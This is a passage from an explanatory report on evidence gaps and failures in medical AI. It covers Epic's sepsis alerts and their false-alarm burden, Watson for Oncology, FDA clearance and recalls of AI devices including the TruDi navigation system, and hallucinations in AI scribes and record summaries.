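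Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site and on every measure. On the same encounters, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14%. Version 2 also depends much less on the doctor's suspicion. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

Dutta and colleagues reached a similar result in a silent trial of 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. Under the definition of sepsis used to train the model, accuracy did not fall when they excluded scores generated after the first blood culture or antibiotic order. It fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded scores generated after the first lactate order.

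The differences between sites matter for any hospital that plans to copy another's settings. A cut-off of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of cases as a cut-off of 37 at Emory. If Michigan had adopted Emory's cut-off, it would have had fewer alarms but missed more than 40% of its cases. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting infections patients caught before admission than those that develop in hospital, which would explain the weaker results at the two specialist centers.

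The mix of patients also affects the AUROC. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and few of these patients had sepsis. A model can fairly easily rank them below patients with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 for all encounters but only 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. The lower number is more relevant to a hospital that wants to use the model on its wards.

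The figures also leave out some patients with sepsis. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if a blood count isn't available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. A cut-off that catches 60% of the other cases therefore catches only 42% of all cases, though software could hardly have given much warning about people who were so ill on arrival.

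Many hospitals have not moved to the better version. In August 2025, more than four years after the Michigan test, Epic reported that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organizations were still using version 1. Part of the reason may be that Epic recommends at least 35,000 patient encounters for local training, which a small hospital may take years to accumulate.

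### One thousand encounters at Michigan

Most of the alarms at Michigan were false despite a seemingly good AUROC of 0.82. The table shows the Michigan figures for version 2 scaled to 1,000 encounters.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 25 | 163 | 188 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 796 | 812 |
| Total | 41 | 959 | 1,000 |

With 4.1% of encounters involving sepsis, there are 41 cases. The model catches 60% of them, or about 25, and misses 16. Specificity of 83% means that it wrongly flags the other 17% of the 959 patients without sepsis, which is 163 people. PPV is 25 of 188, or 13%. The general formula is

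PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

where prevalence is the share of encounters with sepsis. For half of Michigan's alarms to be real, the model could wrongly flag only 25 of the 959, so its specificity would have to rise from 83% to about 97%.

False alarms are also more common among older patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 without local training on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. At a cut-off of 25, the model flagged 32% of patients over 69 who did not have sepsis, and less than 1% of those under 34. But it caught 67% of sepsis cases in the older group and only 35% in the younger one. Using one cut-off for all groups had a similar effect in the chest X-ray models.

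### Counting every alert

The table for Michigan counts each patient once. A patient counts as a success if the score crosses the cut-off at any time before sepsis begins, even four days before. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and the median Michigan patient received 93 of them. A nurse who sees an alert needs to know whether the patient is about to get worse. Researchers test this by checking, for each score, whether sepsis followed within a few hours.

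The PPV is much lower when it is calculated per score instead of per patient. In an invented example, ten patients each spend ten hours above the cut-off, producing 40 high scores per patient and 400 in all. One patient develops sepsis at the end of the ten hours, so the PPV per patient is 1 in 10. Only 16 of the 400 scores came within four hours before the sepsis, so the PPV per score over that window is 4%.

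At Michigan, the actual positive predictive value was 13% per patient but about 1.5% per score when Wong and colleagues looked for sepsis within the next four hours. Staff would have had to handle or silence 69 alerts for each one followed by sepsis in that time. With a 12-hour window, the number was 35 at Michigan and between 21 and 26 at the other sites.

Tuttle and colleagues found a similar gap at their three hospitals. When they measured performance per score instead of per patient, the PPV dropped from 14.5% to 4%, or from 6 false alerts for every true one to 24, and the AUROC dropped from 0.86 to 0.62. They argue that the usual per-patient method overstates a model's performance because it treats patients with and without sepsis differently. For patients with sepsis, it used the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignored earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis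 also tended to go home sooner, which left less time for a false alarm.

The AUROC of 0.62 may be unusually low, and low PPV is the more consistent finding. Dutta and colleagues also counted by score, looking eight hours ahead, and found an AUROC of 0.84, but they had trained the model locally and Tuttle and colleagues had not. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUROC separately for each hour of the stay and then averaged the results, so the model could not score higher simply by predicting more sepsis soon after arrival, when it is most common.

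Hospitals often reduce the number of alerts by muting a patient's alarm for several hours after it first sounds. In a simulation by Tuttle and colleagues, an eight-hour mute lowered the AUROC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later true ones. The per-patient figures are more relevant to a hospital that uses the score to build a watchlist for a team to review once or twice a day, while the per-score figures are closer to what a doctor experiences with pop-up alerts.

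### Missed cases, false alarms and deaths

These tests show that version 1 missed most sepsis cases in Michigan and Houston, and that both versions usually raise far more false alarms than true ones. They do not show that either version caused a death. Doctors may still catch a case that the model misses. In 85% of cases in the data Kamran and colleagues used, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

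The model could still cause harm if staff took the absence of an alert as reassurance or stopped responding after too many false alerts, or if doctors gave antibiotics to people who didn't need them. The validation studies did not measure how often any of this happened.

Evidence that the model helps patients is also thin. Cull and colleagues compared one health system before and after it introduced an alert based on version 1, and found 44% lower odds of death in hospital from sepsis afterwards. Dutta and colleagues warn that the fall may partly reflect a change in who was counted. Suppose 20 of 100 patients with sepsis die. If staff become more alert and also record 60 patients with mild cases they would once have overlooked, all of whom survive, the odds of death fall by 43%, from 20:80 to 20:140, although the same number of people died.

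A 2022 randomized trial by Tarabichi and colleagues provides better evidence. In the emergency department at MetroHealth in Cleveland, patients received antibiotics sooner when an early warning based on Epic's model went to both the clinician and a pharmacist. Because the trial tested the alert and the pharmacist together, it can't isolate the alert's effect. It was also too small to determine whether the combination reduces deaths.

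Other sepsis algorithms have somewhat more support. The review *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis* found nine papers, from five research groups, that measured deaths after hospitals started using one. All nine reported fewer deaths, and in five the difference was statistically significant. But only one group adjusted for differences between patients treated before and after the algorithm was introduced. Wong and colleagues did not measure the effect of version 2 of Epic's model on deaths, and they call for research on it.

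In Epic's more recent reply, reported in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, a spokesperson said that most of the studies Patel and colleagues reviewed had tested first-generation models, and that the current sepsis model can be adapted to each site. The spokesperson also cited the test at four health systems as independent validation. That is fair with respect to accuracy, but the same test found a heavy burden of false alarms, and it appeared more than three years after Epic released version 2.

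### Watson for Oncology

IBM sold Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, with even less evidence of how it affected patients. IBM developed the program with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and marketed it to hospitals around the world. In 2017 the health news site STAT reported that IBM had not run clinical trials to find out whether the program worked.

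The following year, STAT obtained internal IBM slides that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations. According to the slides, IBM's engineers and the center's doctors had trained the program on a small number of synthetic cases, which the doctors had made up, rather than on real patient records. The advice reflected the views of a few specialists for each type of cancer. In one example, the program recommended a drug combination that included bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although bevacizumab carried a prominent warning about serious bleeding. Sloan Kettering said this was a test of the system and involved no real patient. IBM said it had improved the program using customer feedback and new scientific evidence.

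The slides are good evidence that people inside IBM knew of the problem, but they do not show how often the program gave dangerous advice or whether that advice injured anyone. Published studies don't answer these questions either, because most measured how often the program agreed with local doctors. Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) found that it agreed with experts at a Bangalore hospital in 93% of breast cancer cases. This is reassuring for routine cases, but the dangerous errors could all be in the other 7%, and agreement does not show that patients live longer.

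### Tests that would have exposed the faults

Epic could have found the main fault in version 1 by testing it on old records from a hospital outside its development group. The test would have needed to define sepsis by clinical signs instead of billing codes, and count only the scores from before a doctor ordered antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test. Kamran and colleagues later did almost exactly this with routine data. Adding more hospitals alone would not have been enough, because a test that kept Epic's definition of sepsis could still have produced good results.

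A silent trial at each hospital would have revealed the burden of alerts. Mass General Brigham ran version 2 silently for over five months before considering whether to show the scores to clinicians. A hospital can use such a trial to choose its own cut-off and count how many alerts a nurse would get in a shift. Silent trials are much easier to run before launch. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but their hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care.

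IBM needed to use real patients' records for Watson for Oncology, including records of people with bleeding, kidney failure and other complications. Oncologists who had not helped train the program could have judged its recommendations alongside doctors' recommendations, without knowing which were which. For the bevacizumab error, IBM needed a simpler safeguard, an automatic check of each recommended drug against its safety warnings.

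## Devices cleared without trials on patients

Unlike Epic's sepsis model, software that reads scans or guides a surgeon's instruments usually needs the FDA's permission before sale, but makers can often get it without testing the product on patients. For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial, and only 3 to a study of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The true numbers are probably somewhat higher, because the researchers found registered trials through links on the FDA's summary pages and would have missed any that weren't linked. They note that a lack of published evidence doesn't prove that oversight was poor.

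### How 510(k) clearance works

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. High-risk devices generally need premarket approval, the strictest route, which usually requires clinical trials. New kinds of devices with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo review. Most other AI devices use 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already sold. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found that 668 of 691 AI devices had taken the 510(k) route and only 3 had gone through premarket approval.

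The maker chooses an older device, called the predicate, that has the same intended use, and lists how the new one differs. If the technology is different, the maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no new kinds of safety question. The evidence often comes from laboratory tests or stored scans. If the FDA agrees, it sends a clearance letter, and the maker can start selling the device. The new device can then serve as the predicate for a later one.

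A device that uses AI can have a predicate that doesn't, because the intended use can stay the same when the technology changes. In a hypothetical example, doctors use a program to trace the outline of the heart by hand on an ultrasound image and measure how well it pumps. In the next version, a neural network draws the outline, but the program still measures pumping, so the old version can be the predicate. The company runs both versions on 200 stored scans, shows that the measurements agree and gets clearance. It doesn't have to show that patients do as well when doctors rely on the automatic outline. Lin and colleagues cite an estimate that a third of AI devices cleared through 510(k) descend from devices without AI.

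The route spares makers from repeating trials for every small improvement, and stored scans may be enough to test a simple measuring tool. But each new device is compared only with its chosen predicate, an earlier device that may itself have had little testing. Lin and colleagues warn that small added risks can therefore build up over generations of a device.

### Three clearances for one navigation system

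TruDi is a navigation system for ear, nose and throat surgery. A pad near the patient's head generates a magnetic field, and a sensor in the tip of the surgeon's instrument detects it. The system uses the sensor's signal to calculate the tip's position and shows it on a scan taken before the operation. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, sold the system. The FDA cleared the first version for sinus procedures under the name Acclarent ENT Navigation System (FDA, 2018).

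In January 2020 the FDA cleared version 2 of Acclarent's system, which surgeons could also use at the base of the skull. Its predicates, the earlier devices it was compared with, were Acclarent's first version, which used the same magnetic tracking, and a German company's system already cleared for some skull base operations. To support the wider use, Acclarent submitted bench tests, including a comparison with a precise robot, and tests on cadavers, but no data from patients.

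Version 3 followed in July 2023, with version 2 as its predicate. According to the FDA's published summary, clinical data "was not necessary". In simulated operations, the position error averaged 0.63 mm for the first version, 1.1 mm for version 2 and 1.2 mm for version 3. All three averages are within the system's 2 mm specification, and the tests may not have been identical, but the average error grew while each version counted as equivalent to the one before.

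### Changing the software after clearance

The maker of a cleared device must apply for a new clearance if it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The maker decides whether a change meets that test. If it decides the change does not, it records its reasons in its own files and releases the update. For many changes that do need clearance, it can file a "Special" 510(k), a faster review that compares the device with the maker's own earlier version. The FDA can also approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the maker will test them. The maker can then make those changes without applying again.

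The FDA cleared version 3 of TruDi as a Special 510(k) in 28 days, with no change control plan, according to the database entry *K231862 TruDi® Navigation System V3 (FG-2000-00)*. The new software functions included a 3D display of the path to a target and manual editing of segmentation (the outlining of structures on a scan). The published summary doesn't mention AI. It gives figures for how accurately the system locates an instrument, but none for how accurately it identifies anatomy or for the safety of the path it suggests.

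Acclarent announced the AI features in 2021, between the two clearances. It is unclear from public records whether the features went on sale under the January 2020 clearance. They may have, since version 3 used the 2020 version as its predicate and the FDA files a 2023 recall of TruDi software under the 2020 clearance too.

### Reports before and after the AI

TruDi had been on the market for about three years when Acclarent added machine learning to identify parts of the patient's anatomy and calculate the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chose. Until then, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, according to Reuters. These reports, which are unconfirmed, include injuries to at least 10 patients from late 2021 to November 2025. Most of the reports describe the system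 misinforming surgeons about where their instruments were inside the patient's head. Cerebrospinal fluid, the liquid around the brain, leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Both stroke patients sued in Texas. In June 2022, a surgeon inflated a small balloon to widen the opening of one of Erin Ralph's sinuses. She alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, and that this led to a damaged carotid artery, which supplies the brain, and then a blood clot. She spent five days in intensive care, and surgeons removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. Donna Fernihough had a similar operation in May 2023. She alleges that her carotid artery "blew" and that she had a stroke the same day.

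In her suit, Fernihough also alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in TruDi "as a marketing tool", that the surgeon warned the company of unresolved problems, and that Acclarent lowered its safety standards and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify these claims, and a court order keeps the supporting material private.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what it measured. It could be a reasonable target if the software's outline of a sinus had to overlap an expert's by 80%, but it would be alarming if the software was allowed to misplace an artery in one patient out of five.

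The same surgeon performed both operations. He had been a paid consultant to Acclarent since 2014 and received more than $550,000 through 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. His lawyer told Reuters that he could not comment because of patient privacy and the lawsuits.

Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed TruDi. The FDA's 2020 clearance record lists Acclarent as the distributor and Biosense Webster (Israel), another Johnson & Johnson company, as the manufacturer. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, told Reuters there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system or its AI and any alleged injury. It said the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

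The courts have not yet answered that question. In August 2023 Ralph asked a Texas court to let her gather evidence from Acclarent before she sued, which Bishop's *AI Litigation Update* describes as an early sign of litigation reaching companies that make medical AI. The trial court granted an order, but in June 2024 an appeals court in Fort Worth told it to withdraw the order (Walker, *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, 2024). According to Law360's *Texas Court* (2024), the appeals court held that her lawyer's arguments, even if they counted as evidence, didn't meet the requirements for questioning a company representative before a suit. The ruling did not address whether TruDi had injured her. Her later lawsuit and Fernihough's were still open in February 2026.

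### Why the rise in reports doesn't prove that AI caused injuries

The FDA received 8 reports about TruDi in about three years before the device included AI and at least 100 in about four years after, a roughly ninefold rise from fewer than 3 a year to about 25. If surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often, the rate of reports per operation did not change, but the FDA's database has no usage figures to check this.

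The number of reports can also rise when the number of incidents doesn't. The FDA sometimes receives several reports about one event. People may also report more once they hear of a problem. When Acclarent recalled some TruDi software in 2023, it asked hospitals to report any further problems to the company. The law firm Morgan & Morgan has advertised for injured TruDi patients in its *Dangerous Medical Device Recall*, which could prompt more reports.

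AI was not the only thing that changed, either. The 2020 clearance had opened the way to operations at the base of the skull, where a small error is more dangerous. Leaks of cerebrospinal fluid and, rarely, carotid injuries happen in sinus surgery without AI. TruDi also had several faults in its instruments and software that could make it show a position wrongly:

| Recall began | What the company recalled | Fault |
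|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Three lots of suction instruments | Calibration errors made the system show the tip's orientation wrongly |
| November 2021 | 1,543 suction instruments | Wrong calibration could make the displayed position inaccurate |
| September 2023 | 141 systems, when used with a scraping tool called a curette | Software showed the curette's tip in the wrong place |
| October 2025 | 1,198 instrument adapters | Some versions did not work accurately with some versions of the patient tracker |

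The first recall, in RecallCheck's *TruDi NAV Suction, TDNS090Z, 90 Degree Tip Angle*, came two years before the AI was added, so TruDi could display an instrument incorrectly without the AI. The second began within weeks of the AI's launch. In the recall notice in RegDataLab (2021), the company warned that the miscalibrated instruments could lead to carotid damage or a leak of cerebrospinal fluid. Both injuries appear in the later reports, though no public record links the instruments to either stroke. The fault in RegDataLab (2025) came from mismatched hardware.

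The 2023 recall is the best evidence that a software update made TruDi less safe. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) gives the cause as "Software Design Change" and lists skull base damage among the possible results. But it doesn't mention AI, and the recall affected only 141 systems. TruDi locates an instrument by magnetic tracking, while the AI that Acclarent described identifies anatomy and plans a path, so an AI error would most likely appear as a mislabelled structure or an unsafe path. Still, adding AI could have disturbed the tracking software, and the public records contain too little detail to rule that out.

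Better data could settle the question. The makers could publish the number of operations by software version, with duplicate reports removed, and compare hospitals that installed the AI with similar hospitals that had not yet installed it. For each injury, investigators would need the system's logs of which AI features were on and where the screen displayed the instrument. They could compare the displayed position with scans of the injury and replay the data with the AI switched off. If the position was just as wrong without the AI, the AI did not cause the error.

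A trial before launch would probably have been too small to reveal rare injuries. If serious injuries occur in 1 operation in 1,000 without AI and 2 in 1,000 with it, a trial would need about 23,500 operations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would need far fewer patients to measure a more common problem, such as an instrument displayed several millimetres from its true position, which they could check with scans during surgery.

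### Reports about other AI devices

Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of them, about 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The rest may include some AI errors, because reports often lack detail and the FDA removes trade secrets before publishing them. The count excludes reports about AI devices missing from the FDA's list, which the agency says is incomplete.

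A June 2025 report alleged that Sonio Detect, a program that helps analyse prenatal ultrasound scans, mislabelled fetal structures and matched them to the wrong body parts. It did not say any patient was harmed. Samsung Medison, which owns the product, said the report "does not indicate any safety issue" and that the FDA had not asked it to act.

At least 16 other reports said that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses, though none mentioned an injury. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to user confusion or problems displaying data. The company declined to explain every case in full, so outsiders can't check its conclusion. Its product literature says that the AI can misclassify real abnormal rhythms. It also says that the AI greatly reduces false alerts,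 a benefit that wouldn't appear in adverse event reports.

### What recalls reveal about missing tests

A recall means a company has, usually voluntarily, removed or corrected a product that breaks FDA rules. It is firmer evidence of a fault than an adverse event report, because the company has accepted that something needs fixing. It doesn't mean anyone was hurt, and the fix may be as simple as a software update.

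In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices, or 6.3%, in 182 recall events. Of those events, 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all 510(k) devices. Still, the researchers estimated that 96.6% of the AI devices went through their first year after clearance without a recall.

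Many AI devices are recent, which may also skew the comparison with other devices. Any recall the researchers could have found for a device cleared in January 2024 would have been an early one. This would raise the share of early recalls among AI devices even if they were no more likely than other devices to fail early.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. Lee and colleagues counted tests on stored patient data as validation, so the result does not compare devices with and without trials on patients. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices and accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch faster, but they did not test this.

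*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices from FDA authorization until a recall or the end of August 2024. Companies recalled 43 of them, half within 15 months. Both studies drew on the FDA's list of AI devices, so their samples overlap and neither independently confirms the other.

| Type of device | Devices | Recalled |
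|---|---|---|
| With a clinical performance study | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Without one | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information about a study missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

In these raw figures, devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled as those with one. The gap narrowed greatly when Ren and colleagues accounted for other features. For a typical radiology device that combined software with hardware and had no earlier safety reports, they estimated the chance of recall within a year at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost completely. The gap narrowed partly because their statistical method is designed to shrink estimates of uncertain effects.

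Hardware was a much stronger predictor of recalls. Devices that combined software with hardware had more than four times the recall rate of standalone software, even after adjustment. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, which may explain some of the link they found between missing validation and recalls. A lack of clinical testing is a reasonable warning sign for a buyer, but neither study shows that a trial would have prevented the recalls.

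### Few recalls clearly involve an AI error

A company can recall an AI device for a fault unrelated to AI. Lin and colleagues examined 113 recalls of 40 devices. The reasons included a faulty lock that prevented scanning, lubricating grease that left marks on images of the head, and a scanner loud enough to risk hearing loss.

Software problems accounted for 85 of the 113 recalls, but most of these problems can also occur in ordinary software. Some programs lost scans or sent them to several patients' records, and others flipped images or calculated the wrong dose. Only a few recall descriptions clearly suggest a failure to detect disease, such as one citing low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis. One device accounted for 27 of the recalls, so the total is a poor measure of how many products had faults.

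*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined the causes recorded in FDA data for 162 AI device recalls. Software caused 46% of them, compared with 9% of recalls for other 510(k) devices. But software also caused 39% of recalls in a broader group of software-related devices, so AI devices seem to fail much as other software does. Companies were still investigating another 23% of the AI recalls. The FDA's categories include software design and software changes but have none for a model's wrong prediction, so the data don't show how often the AI itself was at fault.

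### Fewer specialists at the FDA

The FDA has fewer people to examine such faults before a device goes on sale, according to five current and former agency scientists who spoke to Reuters. The agency's main unit for assessing AI in medical imaging had grown to about 40 people by early 2025. Its scientists tried to break devices' AI models by testing them in varied clinical situations, and checked whether performance declined over time. About 15 of the 40 then left or lost their jobs in the Trump administration's cost-cutting campaign. A second unit, which wrote policy on digital devices, lost about a third of its roughly 30 staff. Two former employees said some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled.

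A spokesman for the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, said the agency applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product and continues to recruit specialists in digital health and AI. The department did not respond to questions about Sonio Detect.

The cuts can't explain how TruDi reached patients. The FDA cleared version 3 without clinical data in July 2023, before the specialists left.

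## Invented content in medical notes and summaries

AI that writes medical notes can harm patients by putting false information into a record that later clinicians rely on. This harm is slower and less direct than an injury caused by a navigation system like TruDi. AI scribes record a consultation and draft the doctor's note, and similar tools summarize the letters and test results that reach a clinic. Both use generative models, which sometimes hallucinate, producing fluent text that neither their input nor the facts support. Someone at the clinic should check each draft before saving it.

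### Why models write things nobody said

A scribe typically uses a speech-to-text model to turn the recording into a transcript, then a language model to turn the transcript into a note with the usual headings. Either model can add content that wasn't in the recording.

OpenAI's Whisper, a widely used speech-to-text model, was trained on 680,000 hours of audio, according to *Calm-Whisper* (2025). It chooses each word of a transcript to fit both the audio and the words it has already written. During a pause, there is little sound to guide that choice, so the model may add words that often came next in its training data. In one test recording, a speaker trailed off after "Cinderella danced with the prince and", and Whisper added "Thank you for watching!", a phrase common in online videos. Each invented word also affects the choice of the next, so one error can lead to several invented sentences.

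Researchers can isolate this fault with recordings that contain no speech, for which the correct transcript is blank. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, found that one version of Whisper wrote text for 86.9% of such clips, and they cut this rate to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal signals. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier test that found a rate of 40.3% for the same version, so the result depends heavily on the test. In tests for *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three newer models other than Whisper wrote text for 25% to 29% of noise-only recordings. A scribe should fail far less often because a consultation is mostly speech, but it could still invent text during silences while the doctor types or examines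 the patient.

The second step can go wrong even when the transcript is perfect. Language models have learned that medical notes usually include an examination, and may add one that didn't happen. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same consultations through three commercial scribes and found that two of them recorded physical examinations for telephone calls. In one call, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note had an examination section describing the patient's rash. Models can also infer too much from a remark. A clinician quoted by TechTarget had a patient who said she could try to eat more meat for protein, and the scribe recorded that she was vegetarian.

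### The 2023 tests of Whisper

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, tested Whisper on 13,140 short recordings of people telling stories, describing pictures and talking about their lives. They transcribed the recordings in April and again in May 2023, then looked for passages that differed, because invented text tends to change from one run to the next. After checking these by hand, they found that Whisper had invented phrases or whole sentences in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. They judged 38% of the hallucinated transcripts harmful. Some added violence, and others made up names, relationships or illnesses. The true rate of invention was probably higher, since the method missed any invented text that was the same in both runs.

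About 40% of the recordings came from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Whisper hallucinated in 1.7% of their recordings and 1.2% of the others. People with aphasia paused more, and recordings with a larger share of silence were more likely to produce hallucinations. An AI scribe built on such a model could therefore be least reliable for patients whose illness affects their speech.

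These rates are out of date. When the researchers retested the 187 recordings in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 still produced hallucinations. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies produced none on the same recordings, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had picked those recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison would miss any recordings on which only a rival failed. None of the recordings were medical consultations, so 1.4% is not an error rate for clinics. Whisper still matters, partly because developers have trained other models on its transcripts. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) says this can pass on its faults.

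### A false diabetes diagnosis in London

In 2025 a healthy man in his mid-20s received a letter inviting him to the UK's yearly eye screening for people with diabetes, which he didn't have. The day after he opened it, a nurse doing a routine blood test questioned the diagnosis, and they looked through his record together (Nolan, 2025, *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, Fortune).

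One of a patient's AI-written summaries, labelled as the work of a tool called Annie, dated from around the time he had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. It didn't mention tonsillitis. It listed chest pain, shortness of breath and "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", along with type 2 diabetes and doses of medicines he wasn't taking. It gave the original document's source as "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

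The address looks like placeholder text, so the model may have produced a sample letter instead of summarizing the real one. Anima Health, which makes Annie, did not answer Fortune's questions, and the cause remains unknown.

Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the National Health Service (NHS), called the case a one-off human error. He said a staff member who summarizes documents had spotted the mistake and started to correct it, but got distracted and accidentally saved the original version. He added that Anima only suggests codes and a summary, and that a person must review every document. This explains how the false summary got into the record, but not why Annie generated it. The check failed because of an ordinary slip, not because the reviewer trusted the machine too much (automation bias), and nothing in the software stopped the practice from filing a letter from a hospital that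 doesn't exist.

The false diagnosis presumably led to the screening invitation, though nobody has published the exact steps. A false entry can also spread to other records. In a hypothetical case, a practice saves a false diabetes diagnosis as a code in a patient's record. A program that searches for the code adds the patient to a screening list, and a referral letter copies her list of conditions to a surgeon. The hospital's reply mentions diabetes because the referral did. The next AI summary then draws on two documents that seem to confirm each other.

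AI scribes often repeat false statements from their input. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, a study of simulated visits with an interpreter, one scribe carried 11 of 20 interpreter errors into the note and another carried 12. Of the 10 errors made in interpreting the patient's words, one scribe repeated 8 and the other repeated all 10. The London patient could correct his record, but an NHS worker told Fortune that many elderly or less literate patients might never notice such an error.

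### A low-risk registration

Annie was registered with the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), as a Class I device, the lowest risk class, which also includes bandages and examination lights. According to MedDeviceGuide, makers of Class I devices declare their own compliance, while Class IIa devices must be assessed by an outside body. Nolan reported that Anima was seeking Class IIa registration for Annie. In a June 2025 compliance statement, the company had said it was seeking the same registration for its separate voice scribe (Anima, 2025).

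The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) has since clarified which voice tools count as medical devices. According to MedDeviceGuide's summary, a tool that only drafts notes for a clinician to review, with no medical purpose, is not a device, while one that suggests diagnoses for clinicians to rely on is. NHS safety standards apply to both, according to Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS*. Annie summarizes documents rather than speech, so this guidance doesn't settle its status. But the lighter treatment of note-taking tools depends on human review, which failed in the London case.

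### Error rates in AI notes

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026) reports errors from a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis in 2024. Doctors checked 356 of the 7,545 notes an AI scribe had drafted for them. They found hallucinations in 11.5% and omissions in 18%. In 5.3% of notes, an error could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One note wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes. The doctors were volunteers who judged notes from their own visits, usually within hours, so they may have missed details they no longer remembered clearly.

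Fox and colleagues compared notes with transcripts instead. They used 142 consultations, some recorded with actors and some written for the study, and collected 565 notes, most of them in August 2026, from the three scribes. An AI model searched the notes for errors. Two AI reviewers, one of them the same model, then tried to refute those it had rated medium or high importance. At least one of these errors remained after review in 31.3% of notes. The scribes had no access to patient records, which might have supplied missing names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates, the rate was 24.8%.

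Some of the errors were dangerous. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note listed an aspirin allergy. Aspirin is an early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a doctor who believed the note might withhold it. Another note replaced the ibuprofen a patient took for period pain with a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned.

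A doctor who co-wrote the study upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another sample. The samples also included 13 errors that the AI reviewers had rejected. The two clinicians judged all 13 to be real, so the strict count probably leaves out some mistakes. Between 28% and 97% of a sample of notes contained an error, depending on the standard the reviewers used.

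The unit matters too. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Asgari and colleagues in which 50 doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences written by a language model. That sounds low, but if errors fall at random, a note of 20 sentences has a 26% chance of containing at least one:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^20 ≈ 0.26

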